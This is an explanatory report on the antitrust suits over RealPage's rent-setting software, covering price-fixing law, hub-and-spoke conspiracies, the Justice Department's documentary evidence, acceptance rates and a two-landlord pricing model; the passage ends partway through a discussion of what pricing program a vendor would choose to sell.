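# Who Is Liable When Landlords Let Shared Software Set Their Rents

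## The parties, the software and the law of price fixing

Rent-setting software, which its makers call revenue management software, proposes a rent for each available apartment in a building, usually once a day. Many large American landlords license it from the same few companies, chiefly RealPage, of Richardson, Texas. Since late 2022, tenants have sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The US Department of Justice and several state attorneys general have also sued. All the suits rely on antitrust law, which protects competition among sellers. The plaintiffs allege that landlords fixed prices by letting a shared program keep their rents up when they should have been undercutting one another. The defendants deny it. If the plaintiffs are right, it is not obvious who is liable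 for the higher rents.

Four parties are involved in these cases. A property owner holds the building and receives the rent, a property manager runs the building for a fee, often for several owners at once, the vendor makes and operates the software, and the tenant pays the rent. Some companies are both owner and manager, and so the Department of Justice used the word "landlord" for owners, operators and managers alike in its amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). The tenants' settlement class is similarly broad. According to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, it includes anyone who paid rent to an owner, a manager or an owner-operator of a building under a RealPage pricing licence between October 2018 and November 2025. These landlords can be in very different positions.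 An owner who hired a manager who licensed the software is two steps removed from the rent it proposed, while a manager working for several owners may be pricing buildings that compete with each other. The Department counted at least 502 zip codes in which a landlord using RealPage's two main products oversaw properties with different owners.

### The software and its makers

According to the Department of Justice, those two products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management (AIRM), follow much the same steps every night. The program takes the leases signed at a list of peer properties, which are nearby buildings with similar floor plans and rents, and calculates a market minimum and maximum rent for each floor plan. It may recommend a rent above the maximum but never one below the minimum. It then compares the building's leasing so far with a forecast. If leasing is ahead of or behind the forecast,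 the program recommends a change of rent, and it may also recommend one when leasing matches the forecast but the peers' rents have moved. The size of the change depends on an estimate of how many leases the building would gain or lose at each price (a demand curve), which is based partly on the peers' data. A member of staff accepts the recommended price, keeps yesterday's rent or enters another figure (an override), unless the landlord has switched on auto-accept, which puts recommended prices within certain limits into effect without anyone approving each one. The program then converts the floor-plan price into a price for every unit, start date and lease length.

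RealPage has sold three such products, YieldStar, AIRM and Lease Rent Options (LRO). YieldStar grew partly out of software that RealPage bought from Camden Property Trust, a large property owner and manager in Houston. Its successor, AIRM, shares much of its code. LRO belonged to a competitor until RealPage acquired it in 2017. LRO's main developer, Donald Davidoff, told the news organisation ProPublica that he had relied on public market data to head off worries about collusion. LRO's users mostly type in competitors' rents themselves, which they get from public websites or, more questionably, by calling the competitor. YieldStar and AIRM, unlike LRO, use pooled nonpublic data. The vendor combines confidential rents, occupancy and lease terms from competing landlords and uses each landlord's data in pricing for the others. RealPage's main competitor is Yardi, which sold its pricing product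 as RENTmaximizer and later as Revenue IQ. Yardi has a much smaller share of this market. RealPage put its own share at 80% or more, and in 2023 one of its representatives told a prospective client that the nearest competitor had around 12%.

Few tenants knew any of this when ProPublica published its investigation in October 2022. The reporters traced YieldStar's design to Jeffrey Roper, who had been Alaska Airlines' director of revenue management when carriers used common software to share planned fares before the public saw them. The Justice Department eventually reached settlements or consent decrees with eight airlines over that practice. At RealPage, Roper built the warehouse of client data that YieldStar draws on. ProPublica found that ten managers ran 70% of the apartments in one Seattle zip code, and that all ten used RealPage's pricing software in at least some of their buildings.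 Former employees said that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommended prices. The Justice Department later reported a national average of 40–50%, but this used RealPage's own stricter count, which requires a final price within 1% of the recommended one. RealPage replied to ProPublica that it used aggregated data lawfully and that its software prioritized a building's own supply and demand over competitors' rents.

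ProPublica's investigation offered at best suggestive evidence that the software raised rents. At one Seattle building whose owner had adopted YieldStar, rents had risen 42% since 2012, compared with 33% at similar buildings downtown. Rents had barely moved at an older building nearby that used no such software. These comparisons cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other differences between the buildings, and ProPublica acknowledged that the software's role in rising rents was hard to discern. The investigation had stronger evidence that competing landlords on the same streets were sending data to one company and getting prices back, and RealPage acknowledged that it received the data.

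Yet each participant can blame another, and the software itself had no intent. A landlord can say that it only chose a tool, and an owner can blame its manager. Ric Campo, Camden's chief executive, asked ProPublica whether one would rather work on a typewriter or a computer. RealPage can say that it rented out no apartments, charged no rent and left its clients free to decline its suggestions. Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo's RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case* reports that RealPage also said the Justice Department examined its pricing products during the LRO purchase in 2017 and did not object to them.

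These replies have some force. A landlord that buys software to price its apartments more accurately is competing, and so is a vendor that sells good software to as many customers as it can. But steps that are innocent on their own can be unlawful in combination. Each member of an old-fashioned cartel charges a price it would be free to charge alone, and the offence is agreeing on that price. Whether landlords who separately signed up with RealPage did the same depends on what the law counts as an agreement.

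### What counts as an agreement

The federal statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Its Section 1 outlaws every "contract, combination . . . or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would sweep in most of commerce, since every contract restrains somebody, and the Supreme Court accordingly confined it to unreasonable restraints. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, restated the rest of the doctrine in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), in which it let a suit over hotel-pricing software in Atlantic City go forward. A plaintiff must show:

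1. that the defendants made an agreement, in the sense of a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme"; and
2. that the agreement restrains trade unreasonably.

The plaintiff does not have to produce a written or spoken agreement. Conspirators seldom leave one that outsiders can find, so courts accept circumstantial evidence.

However, charging the same price as one's rivals is not an agreement. Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, explained why in a speech, *Should We Fear The Things That Go Beep In the Night?* (2017). She described a desert town in 1970 with three gas stations. Every Monday at six in the morning, the first owner adds five cents to the price on his sign, and at ten he takes it off again. He never discusses this with the others. If they decide to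 follow him, and all three end up charging more permanently, drivers are worse off but nobody has broken the law. No court could sensibly order a seller to ignore prices he can read from across the road, and a court that tried would soon be regulating the price of gasoline.

Ohlhausen also listed the conditions that let the three stations keep this up. They sell an identical product in small, frequent sales, there are few of them, and each posts its price on a big sign. She argued that the pattern generally breaks down if any one of these conditions is missing. Apartments don't meet most of them. Units differ, leases commonly run for a year, and landlords don't post the rents they actually obtain after discounts or on renewals. This could support the tenants' case. If rents moved together anyway, something must have caused it, and a vendor with the true rents of all its clients is a plausible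 cause. But rents in a city also move together without coordination when jobs arrive or construction stops, so parallel conduct alone is rather weak evidence in court.

For this reason courts ask for "plus factors", additional facts that tend to show an agreement. The Third Circuit recognises at least three sorts. The defendants may have had a motive to conspire, they may have acted against their own interest in ways that would be irrational for a firm in a competitive market, or there may be signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as assurances between rivals. The first two count for less in a market with a handful of sellers, where everyone has a motive to keep prices up and gains little from a cut that the others will match at once. Giving confidential prices to a competitor is a stronger sign of agreement, since a firm acting alone would normally guard them. Even this is open to argument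 when the prices go through a vendor, because a landlord that supplies its data to YieldStar benefits from its neighbours' data in return, and so may be acting in its own interest. The plaintiffs find this exchange suspicious because each landlord benefits only if its neighbours also take part.

### Hubs, spokes and shared information

Antitrust lawyers call an agreement that competitors reach through a common partner a hub-and-spoke agreement, with the partner as the hub and the competitors as the spokes. In the rent cases, the landlords' dealings with the hub are easy to show because each landlord took a licence from the vendor. The rim, an agreement among the landlords themselves, is harder to prove. A court may infer one from the circumstances, for instance if each landlord supplied its data and followed the recommended prices knowing that its rivals were doing the same.

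How much else the plaintiffs must prove depends on whether the landlords agreed among themselves, which is the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain agreements outright, and price fixing among competitors is the standard example. Plaintiffs who prove such an agreement have proved a violation, and the defendants cannot argue in defense that the price was fair or that the market was unharmed. Most other restraints fall under the rule of reason, under which the court examines the market and weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

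A case under the rule of reason takes considerably more work than one under the per se rule. To plead a case that could survive the rule of reason, the Justice Department argued that one-bedroom and two-bedroom apartments form separate markets, mapped local submarkets, and gave the share of units using YieldStar or AIRM, which ranged from around 26% to 69% in the submarkets it named. It also had to argue that any benefits were smaller than the harm, which RealPage disputes. Its lawyer Stephen Weissman, whom Rico (2025) quotes in *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*, said that rents in the nonpublic data are typically lower than advertised rents, and that using the data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. That argument could win the case under the rule of reason if the evidence supported it, but it would be irrelevant under the per se rule.

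Some cases can proceed without a rim, that is, an agreement among the landlords themselves. The licences are agreements too, and the Department contended that RealPage's agreements with its many landlords to price with YieldStar or AIRM, taken together, harmed competition.

The Department also brought a Section 1 claim that concerns only the exchange of information. Exchanging confidential data with competitors is not a per se offence, and some exchanges help a market work. Courts look at the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged, and they regard exchanges of current prices as especially dangerous. An exchange can be a violation in its own right or a plus factor that points to an agreement on price. Maurice Stucke, a law professor and former antitrust prosecutor, told ProPublica in 2022 that rivals commit a per se offence if they agree among themselves to use one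 algorithm and share information in order to stabilise prices. He said that sharing information without agreeing to manipulate prices raises a more complex question.

The two claims apply to different landlords. A landlord that overrides every recommended price is unlikely to be a price fixer, but it has still shared its data, and the Department alleged that YieldStar and AIRM kept using rivals' data to calculate unit prices even after an override. A landlord that bought only RealPage's record-keeping or benchmarking products never saw a recommended price, but its licence let RealPage use its data in pricing for others. Such licences gave RealPage confidential data on more than 16 million units, whereas YieldStar and AIRM priced about 3 million. Landlords that use LRO, by contrast, share a pricing program but pool relatively little confidential data. The Department cited LRO as evidence that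 RealPage had less restrictive ways of doing business, though it warned that landlords could misuse LRO too. The tenants' settlement class nevertheless includes people who rented in LRO buildings.

### One agent, many principals

Ohlhausen's speech is better known for another example, in which she asked her audience to replace the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". Bob collects confidential pricing plans from all the sellers in a market and then tells each of them how to price. Ohlhausen concluded that if it is not all right for Bob to do this, it probably is not all right for an algorithm either. In the desert town, each owner could already see the prices on the other two signs. Bob would also learn from all three owners what they plan to charge next week, and he could pick prices that suit them jointly without any owner speaking to another.

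Ohlhausen's example is useful because it lets us judge the arrangement without being distracted by the novelty of the software. But it assumes that Bob has everyone's plans and that the vendor sets its algorithm to maximise prices across the industry. A real vendor might use only public data, or seek the best price for each client separately. The International Center for Law & Economics made a similar point to the Third Circuit when it asked whether several gas stations would break the law by putting the same pricing formula into an Excel spreadsheet. The judges thought the warning was well taken but the comparison too simple. The plaintiffs had alleged that the vendor, Cendyn, gathered the hotels' private data and gave it back to them in the form of prices, and that each hotel was confident the others would not undercut it. On this reasoning, Bob would face little legal risk for selling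 everyone the same textbook on pricing, but he and his customers would face a great deal if he held their confidential information and told them all what to charge.

Ordinary agency law might seem a simpler basis for liability than conspiracy. Its basic rule is that a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, is liable for what the agent does within the scope of its authority. If an owner's leasing agent cheats a tenant over a deposit, the tenant can generally sue the owner, even if the owner didn't know about the fraud. By analogy, the vendor might count as the landlord's agent, which would make the landlord responsible for the rent the vendor's software sets.

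But agency law alone gives the tenant no claim, because it attributes the agent's act to the owner without making a lawful act unlawful. Rent control aside, an owner may ask whatever rent it likes, and so may an agent on its behalf. Section 1 does not apply to a landlord and its own pricing analyst either, because antitrust law treats a firm and its staff as a single decision-maker, which cannot conspire with itself. Now suppose that ten competing landlords hire the same analyst. Each landlord's relationship with the analyst may be unchanged, yet the market may have gone from ten "independent centers of decision-making", the Supreme Court's term for what antitrust law protects, to one. Any wrong would lie in the relationship among the landlords, which ordinary agency law does not cover.

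Once rivals share an agent, what each principal knew about the others matters, although the owner's knowledge was irrelevant in the deposit case. The agent may be liable as the hub of a conspiracy even if it never let an apartment. An agent's duty of loyalty ordinarily requires it to keep its principal's secrets from competitors, but according to the Justice Department, landlords who licensed YieldStar or AIRM agreed that RealPage would use their secrets in pricing for competitors. A landlord's right to override the agent does not by itself rule out price fixing, because rivals fix a price when they agree on it, even if some of them later depart from it. However, a landlord that routinely departed from it would be in a good position to deny that it had ever agreed.

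The same reasoning may also apply to a human property manager who prices neighbouring buildings for different owners. The Department of Justice listed such overlaps among the features that make rental markets prone to coordination, but it did not base a separate claim on them.

### Chronology

ProPublica published its investigation on 15 October 2022, and tenants began filing class actions in late 2022 and early 2023. The Department of Justice sued RealPage on 23 August 2024 and added landlords in an amended complaint on 7 January 2025, according to its *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*. The same source lists proposed consent decrees (settlements that a court enters as enforceable orders) with Cortland on 7 January, Greystar on 8 August, RealPage on 24 November and LivCor on 23 December 2025. *Amended Complaints from DOJ, DC AG Reveal Enforcers' Views of Limits* (Kully and Racowski,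 2025) reports that the District of Columbia amended its own complaint on 8 January 2025. The governors of California and New York signed laws on rent-setting software in October 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a hotel-software case from Nevada, on 20 April 2026. The tenants' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), announced proposed class settlements on 21 July 2026, and the Third Circuit ruled on 29 July. Strupp reports that a filing of 15 October recorded the trial court's approval of the settlements. By December 2026, a District of Columbia judge had taken the jury trial set for 29 March 2027 off the calendar, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

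## What company documents show about who made the pricing decision

RealPage and its clients both say that landlords set their own rents. The main evidence complicating that claim is the emails, training slides and testimony that the Department of Justice quoted in its suit against RealPage and six large landlords: Greystar, Camden, Cortland, Cushman & Wakefield, LivCor and Willow Bridge. The Department's lawyers chose these excerpts to win a case, and they mostly quoted a sentence or two at a time. RealPage settled before any witness could put the excerpts in context at a trial. According to the law firm Patterson Belknap, the proposed settlement resolves the Department's claims without testimony or a ruling on any fact, and RealPage admits nothing.

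The excerpts are still of some value as evidence, because RealPage wrote many of them to train its own staff and clients, often before anyone had sued. But a training slide is better evidence of what RealPage wanted landlords to do than of what landlords actually did.

### From the landlord's records to a recommended price

Suppose a building uses AIRM and charges $2,000 for its standard one-bedroom floor plan. (The rents here are invented, but the Department of Justice described the steps.) Every night RealPage collects the building's records: the rent after discounts, length and status of each lease, the unit's layout and amenities, and the number of people who have visited or applied.

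RealPage adds its information about competing landlords, including those that license only OneSite, its record-keeping product, or one of two analytics products. RealPage also phoned landlords more than 50,000 times a month to ask about occupancy, rents and discounts, and sold the results as a separate product.

The two sides disagree about what share of a city's apartments the software covered. Arizona's attorney general alleged in a state suit that 70% of apartments in Phoenix and 50% in Tucson used it, according to Fronteras Desk's *Arizona AG targets alleged apartment rental price fixing scheme in Phoenix, Tucson*. RealPage (2024) said in a public statement that its share was much smaller than its accusers had alleged. The Department of Justice put the share for YieldStar and AIRM at roughly 26% to 37% in the metropolitan areas it named, none of them in Arizona, and at 35% to 45% with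 OneSite included. Some of the disagreement probably comes from what each side counts, because a building can supply data to the pool without RealPage pricing its apartments.

RealPage fits AIRM's models to pooled data before applying them to any building. It does this three or four times a year, using millions of leases, applications and visitor records from across the country. According to the definitions in the Department of Justice's proposed decree, one model predicts whether a prospective tenant will apply for a unit, and two others predict whether a current tenant will renew, before and after the landlord approves a renewal offer. Every client gets the same fitted parameters, except that landlords who keep their records in Yardi's software may get different ones for the renewal models. AIRM would therefore apply the same formula to the same change in demand at two neighbouring buildings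 with different owners.

AIRM then picks the building's peers, which must offer the same number of bedrooms. If their rents run from $1,850 to $2,200 after discounts, for example, the program can use its demand curve to estimate how many leases the building would lose at $2,010 or $2,050. RealPage told one client that this could turn a $10 increase into a $50 one. If the building's own history is too short, the program uses the records of a similar "surrogate" property. One of the country's largest landlords used surrogates at over 80% of its properties. Buildings that share surrogates get similar demand curves, so their recommended prices tend to converge.

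### Limits on price cuts

RealPage built several rules into YieldStar and AIRM that could change the result. The Department of Justice calls these rules guardrails. The simplest sets a floor at the peers' minimum rent, here $1,850, no matter how many one-bedrooms are vacant.

When demand weakened, the program applied a rule that RealPage called the governor. If the program calculated that today's best price was $1,950 but would bring in less revenue than yesterday's, it recommended a recent average instead, perhaps $1,995. If the best price would bring in more revenue, the program recommended it, although AIRM sometimes capped increases at 5%.

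Another rule, revenue protection, applied when the program forecast that a building would miss its occupancy target. The program then lowered the target and calculated the price that would earn the most from fewer leases. Landlords could not switch this rule off. In June 2023 one landlord complained that something in the model must be broken, because the landlord had many vacancies in the busy summer season and the program was not cutting rents by much. RealPage explained that the program still forecast more revenue from leasing fewer units at higher prices.

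Once a floor plan reached its target, the program treated it as sold out and recommended the highest rent among its peers at competing properties, $2,200 in the example. Before 2022, RealPage had based this recommendation on the landlord's own records, setting it at 95% of the highest rent the floor plan had recently achieved.

The Department argues that these rules could work against a landlord's own interest, which courts treat as a sign of agreement. That argument is doubtful for revenue protection, because any seller may earn more from fewer sales at a higher price, and a landlord with no competitors in the program might want the same rule. The governor is harder to explain by a landlord's independent interest, because it replaced the price that the program had calculated as best. A cautious landlord might not want to lower rents because of a noisy forecast, but the same caution would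 apply to raising them.

RealPage replies that its software recommends increases, decreases and no change, and its spokeswoman told Fronteras Desk that it often recommends lower rents. RealPage also denies that it ever recommends keeping vacant units off the market, and says its clients have fewer vacancies than the national average. These claims and the Department's account could all be true. A program can recommend many cuts while making each one smaller than it would otherwise have been, and an apartment can stay on the market at a rent the program predicts no one will pay. It would help to know how often the guardrails changed a recommendation, but the Department gave no such figure, and RealPage did not say in its statement how many of its recommendations were reductions.

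### Who approved the price

The building's property manager was supposed to review the recommended prices by 9:30 each morning. She could accept them all at once. If she wanted to keep yesterday's rent or enter her own price, she had to do so one floor plan at a time and write down a reason. RealPage told managers that the reason had to rest on information unavailable to the program, such as renovations in the building, and not just a preference for another price.

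The manager sent her reasons to a pricing adviser, usually a RealPage employee. Some landlords employed their own advisers, whom RealPage trained and tested over several days. Within an hour, the adviser put the agreed prices into effect and referred any dispute to the manager's regional supervisor. A manager who wanted to cut the rent when the program recommended an increase could therefore expect her boss to hear about it. One client complained to RealPage that the design made it hard to do anything but accept the recommendation.

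RealPage says it never punished clients for declining a recommendation. The documents the Department quoted do not contradict this, because the landlord's supervisor, not RealPage, made the final decision in a dispute. The procedure took discretion from the person at the building and gave much of it to the landlord's head office. One client told RealPage that it valued the adviser for stopping property managers from acting on emotion. A landlord that set up this procedure can hardly claim that RealPage took the decision away from it, although RealPage would have trouble claiming that it only supplied suggestions.

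According to the Department of Justice, landlords who bought the advisory service also agreed to quote only the program's prices to prospective tenants, to change leasing agents' commissions so that they rewarded revenue growth, and to judge the software by revenue rather than occupancy. In at least 683 zip codes, the same RealPage adviser handled buildings run by different landlords, and RealPage did nothing to keep competing buildings from sharing an adviser. These advisers come close to Ohlhausen's "guy named Bob", except that a landlord could still refuse their advice.

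Auto-accept removed even the morning review for price changes within set limits, which were 3% a day and 8% a week by default. Landlords could change these limits or turn the feature off. Under the defaults, a recommended price of $2,050 would replace the $2,000 rent without anyone looking at it, while a recommended price of $2,100 would wait for the manager. If the landlord had chosen partial auto-accept, the $2,100 recommendation would instead raise the rent to $2,060 at once.

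RealPage told its staff to confirm that auto-accept was on when they set up a new client. In internal training, it described its long-term aim as having clients trust the program enough to accept all its recommendations. If a landlord refused auto-accept, advisers were to suggest turning it on with limits of 0%, which had no effect on rents but meant that later conversations would only be about widening the limits. The Department says that a significant number of landlords delegated their pricing through auto-accept or similar settings, but it doesn't say how many, or how wide their limits were.

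### How the price reached the tenant

When the program turned the floor plan's price into a grid of unit prices, it adjusted for amenities and for how long each unit had been empty. It also added a premium, but never a discount, based on how many other leases would end at the same time. If the building already had too many leases ending next June, a new tenant would pay more for a lease ending that month than for one a month shorter or longer.

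Landlords could choose to have the program count their competitors' expected vacancies here as well. RealPage recommended this, and one of the largest landlords did it at 98% of its properties. RealPage also used pooled nonpublic data to set the threshold at which the premiums began, and landlords could not change that threshold. So if the manager rejected $2,050 and kept the rent at $2,000, the grid might still show $2,030 for a 12-month lease, partly because of the program's data on the building across the street.

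Leasing agents quoted tenants prices from the grid. RealPage told agents not to show tenants the grid and discouraged haggling over the rent. It also advised landlords to stop offering concessions, such as a free month or a waived fee. In a 2023 presentation to clients, it reported that the share of units with concessions had fallen from about 30% in 2013 to under 15%. Some of that fall may be unrelated to RealPage, since landlords also offer fewer concessions when apartments are scarce.

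### What landlords kept

RealPage argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), filed in a suit against a New York statute, that each client expresses its own strategy through more than 100 settings and has always had complete discretion over its prices. The Department's account supports some of this. Landlords defined their own floor plans, set the number of units they wanted to fill, chose their auto-accept limits and could ask RealPage to add or remove peers.

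In practice, some of these choices gave clients less control than they appeared to. One prominent client asked why the program was comparing its building with properties more than 100 miles away when there were suitable ones within five miles. RealPage answered that without the distant properties, the building would be at the top of its market, making it harder for AIRM to recommend increases. The client could ask for different comparison properties, but it first had to notice which ones RealPage had picked.

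The same difficulty affects the power to refuse a price. RealPage's *Six Reasons Your Property Needs a Revenue Management System*, a marketing page, tells landlords that people cannot quickly and accurately calculate all the variables that affect a rent. It also assures them that property managers can override the program. If both statements are true, as they may well be, the manager has full authority to reject a recommended price but little ability to tell whether it is a good one.

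### Acceptance rates

Each side has a figure for how often landlords followed the program, or at least a description:

| Source | What counts as acceptance | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Former employees who spoke to ProPublica | Not stated | As many as 90% |
| RealPage's own measure, reported by the Department of Justice | Final floor-plan price within 1% of the recommended price | 40–50% |
| Department of Justice | Within 2.5% | Nearly 60% |
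| Department of Justice | Within 5% | More than 85% |
| RealPage in its New York suit | Not stated | Clients deviate "a significant percentage of the time" |

The 40–50% figure covers new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. The two figures differ mostly because of how acceptance is defined. If the program recommends $2,050 and the manager keeps the rent at $2,000, RealPage counts a rejection, even though the two prices are within 2.5% of each other. Counting every price within 5% of the recommendation as accepted gives a figure near the one from the former employees, though they may have meant something else.

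A wide definition of acceptance exaggerates the program's influence when the recommended changes are small. If the program seldom recommended a change of more than 5%, a manager who never changed the rent would still be within 5% of the recommended price on most days. Multifamily Insiders' *Playing Telephone with Multifamily Revenue Management*, an industry blog post, makes a similar point. Its author thinks the 90% figure is a huge overstatement, but adds that high acceptance would be unremarkable anyway, because most recommendations are small and uncontroversial. Even under RealPage's strict measure, a manager who keeps the rent at $2,000 when the program recommends $2,015 is counted as having accepted the increase she declined.

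A low acceptance rate does not show independence either. Suppose the program recommends a 2% increase on ten occasions, and the manager accepts five and keeps the existing rent on the other five. Her acceptance rate is 50%, and the rent has risen by about 10%. Some overrides also set rents above the recommendation. At a RealPage meeting in May 2021, one landlord's representative said the program had been too slow at about a third of the communities they managed, and that they were charging more than it recommended. The figures in the table combine overrides above and below the recommendation, though only pricing below it suggests competition.

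### What competitors told one another

That May 2021 meeting was one of RealPage's monthly user groups, where clients voted on proposed changes to the software. Over about fifteen minutes, representatives of fifteen landlords typed their plans for renewals and concessions into the chat. Nearly all of those the Department of Justice quoted were raising rents or cutting concessions. Someone from Willow Bridge asked, with a smiley, "Are we deciding as a group to remove hesitation?" LivCor's representative later testified that similar discussions had happened many times between early 2020 and mid-2022.

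The chat is evidence of direct contact among the landlords in the alleged conspiracy, and it took place at a meeting organised by RealPage, the alleged hub. The question may have been a joke, and landlords acting alone would also have raised rents as demand came back after the pandemic, but a landlord acting alone has no need to tell fourteen competitors about it. RealPage seems to have seen the risk eventually. In late 2022, after the press reports, it began warning user groups not to discuss prices, discounts or anything else that might affect prices.

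Landlords also contacted one another without RealPage. In January 2018, Willow Bridge's director of revenue management asked her counterpart at Greystar how it used auto-accept, and received Greystar's daily and weekly limits. In September 2020, Camden's director asked Greystar and LivCor what increases they were getting on renewals. Both told him, and Camden then raised its own cap on renewal increases to match LivCor's gains. In Minnesota, when one property manager held back because of "price fixing laws", a manager at Cushman & Wakefield told Greystar's manager that she was happy to keep sharing.

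The Camden emails may be the most damaging for a landlord, because they connect a competitor's answer to a change in the landlord's own pricing. They are weak evidence about RealPage's role, since the three companies could have had the same exchange without the software. The software was more directly involved in September 2021, when a Cortland manager got two competitors' rents by phone to decide what to do about YieldStar's recommended prices. RealPage cites human review as evidence that landlords priced independently, but in this case the reviewer was consulting competitors.

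### What landlords knew about the pool

RealPage says that no client sees another client's data. The Department of Justice accepts that YieldStar and AIRM did not display rivals' leases, although they did show each landlord a smoothed minimum and maximum for its peers. The department's case depends on the programs using rivals' data and on landlords knowing that they did.

The documents are fairly strong on that point. A revenue management director at Greystar testified that she understood that Greystar and its competitors had agreed with RealPage to pool their data. A Willow Bridge executive with a client worried about unsophisticated competitors nearby asked RealPage to confirm that YieldStar would have those competitors' actual leases, not only their advertised rents. Before signing up, other landlords asked which of their neighbours used the software.

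Landlords could know about the pool without agreeing to raise rents together, and the evidence of such an agreement is more suggestive than conclusive. RealPage often told clients that "a rising tide raises all ships", and one of its vice presidents said landlords did better when everyone succeeded than when they competed in a way that kept the industry down. Several landlords said they would like their competitors to use the software too. That is consistent with a conspiracy, but a landlord who had agreed to nothing might also hope that its neighbours would price sensibly.

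RealPage says it has since removed other landlords' nonpublic data from the calculation of recommended prices, and that it did so in response to legislation, not because the earlier version was unlawful. According to the Department of Justice, RealPage has also agreed to remove or redesign the features that limited price cuts. These changes don't alter what landlords had already joined. The Department's 2017 review doesn't settle the matter either. RealPage told Bloomberg Government that its products still worked basically as they had in 2017, but it launched AIRM in 2020 and tied the sold-out price to competitors' rents in 2022.

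When the Department of Justice announced its suit, it quoted a landlord who had told RealPage that using other subscribers' data to suggest rents was "classic price fixing". The full complaint identifies the speaker as a potential client, so the remark is weak evidence of what landlords already in the pool believed. A 2018 RealPage training deck is better evidence. In it, staff who sold LRO explained to clients why RealPage could not update competitors' rents for them, even when those competitors also used LRO: "That could be considered price collusion, and it's illegal."

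## Economic models and experiments on rivals that share a pricing program

A landlord who can always decline a recommended price may accept it for an innocent reason, such as the program forecasting demand better than the landlord can. Or the landlord may accept it because it expects its competitors to accept their recommended prices too. Company emails rarely show which reason applied. Economists have studied this question with small mathematical models, experiments in which volunteers play competing firms for money, and simulations in which programs set prices against each other.

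These models and experiments describe three ways pricing software can lead to high rents. The vendor may pool its clients' data, so that each landlord sets rents using information it would not have had alone. The vendor may design the program to maximize its clients' joint profit. Or landlords may use separate programs, with no common vendor, that never learn to undercut one another. Different parties could have prevented the harm in each case, and only maximizing joint profit looks much like an ordinary cartel.

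### Two landlords and one program

Suppose that two landlords own similar buildings on the same street. If the first asks a rent of p₁ and the second asks p₂, the first lets

q₁ = 100 − 2p₁ + p₂

apartments, and the second lets q₂ = 100 − 2p₂ + p₁. When the first landlord raises its rent by 1, two tenants leave, and one of them moves across the street. The numbers are imaginary, and to keep the arithmetic short the buildings cost nothing to run.

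If the landlords price separately, the first chooses the rent that maximises p₁(100 − 2p₁ + p₂), which is (100 + p₂)/4. The second follows the same rule. Both rules are satisfied only when each landlord charges 33.33. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, because neither landlord can earn more by changing its rent alone. Each then lets about 67 apartments and earns about 2,222.

Now both landlords license a program that maximises their joint profit. When both rents rise by 1, each landlord loses one tenant instead of two, because tenants can't save money by switching to the other landlord. At a shared rent of p, each lets 100 − p apartments, and the profit p(100 − p) is highest at p = 50. Each landlord then lets 50 apartments and earns 2,500. Rents have risen by half, the number of tenants has fallen by a quarter, and profit has risen by one eighth.

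A landlord can earn even more by overriding the program. If its neighbour accepts the program's rent of 50, the landlord's best rent is (100 + 50)/4 = 37.50. It then lets 75 apartments and earns 2,812.50. The neighbour earns 1,875, less than before it bought the software.

| | Neighbour accepts 50 | Neighbour overrides to 37.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord accepts 50 | Landlord 2,500, neighbour 2,500 | Landlord 1,875, neighbour 2,812.50 |
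| Landlord overrides to 37.50 | Landlord 2,812.50, neighbour 1,875 | Landlord 2,343.75, neighbour 2,343.75 |

A landlord earns more this month at 37.50 than at 50, whatever its neighbour charges. If it considers only this month's profit, it has no reason to accept a recommendation of 50 unless doing so makes its neighbour more likely to accept too. This is why landlords' adherence to the program's recommendations matters so much in the rent cases. If users override a program that recommends 50 to everyone, they gain little from it. A landlord that regularly accepts such a price, against its immediate interest, behaves as though it had some assurance that the others will accept it too.

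Repetition can provide that assurance. An override earns the landlord an extra 312.50 once. If the neighbour responds by going back to 33.33 for good, the landlord loses about 278 in every later month, so a landlord that expects to still be renting out homes there next year would rather accept the recommended rent. But the neighbour has to notice the override, and outsiders find it hard to observe rents after discounts. The vendor receives those rents every night. In *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, the economist Joseph Harrington (2026) argues that this makes a pricing vendor a more effective hub than a manufacturer that tries to keep shops to its suggested retail price. The vendor can check compliance almost perfectly, adjust the collusive price to each submarket, and threaten to withdraw the software from a client that cheats. RealPage denies that it punished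 clients for declining a price, and the threat of withdrawal so far rests more on theory than on evidence.

Landlords can gain from the recommended price without following it exactly. If both charge 5% less, or 47.50, each still earns about 2,494. Even at 40, a fifth below the recommendation, each earns 2,400 and keeps nearly two thirds of the gain from full adherence. It therefore matters whether neighbours depart from the recommended price at the same time. Two landlords that both settle at 45 are still acting as a cartel, though at a slightly lower price, while one that drops to 37.50 alone is competing.

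Either landlord could have prevented the rent of 50 by setting its own rent. The vendor could also have prevented it by having the program find each client's best rent given what the neighbours charge. The vendor is better placed than the landlords to know that something is wrong, because it chose the program's objective.

### What a vendor would choose to sell

The example assumes that the vendor wants its clients' joint profit to be high, but a vendor earns its money from licences. In *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, Harrington (2022) asked what kind of program would bring in the most licence revenue. In his model, one vendor offers its program in many markets, each with two competing firms and fluctuating demand. Each firm decides separately whether to pay a flat fee for the program, which varies the firm's price with demand. A firm that doesn't sign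 up sets a single price.

The most a firm will pay for the program is the difference between its profit with it and its profit without it. In the example of the two landlords, with steady demand and a program that always recommends 50, a landlord whose neighbour already has the program earns 2,500 by signing up and 2,812.50 by declining. The vendor would have to pay that landlord 312.50 to take the software. But if the two landlords agree to sign up together or not at all, each earns 2,500 with the program and 2,222 without it, so each will pay up to 278. A program that recommends the cartel price is therefore worth buying only for landlords who have some understanding with each other.

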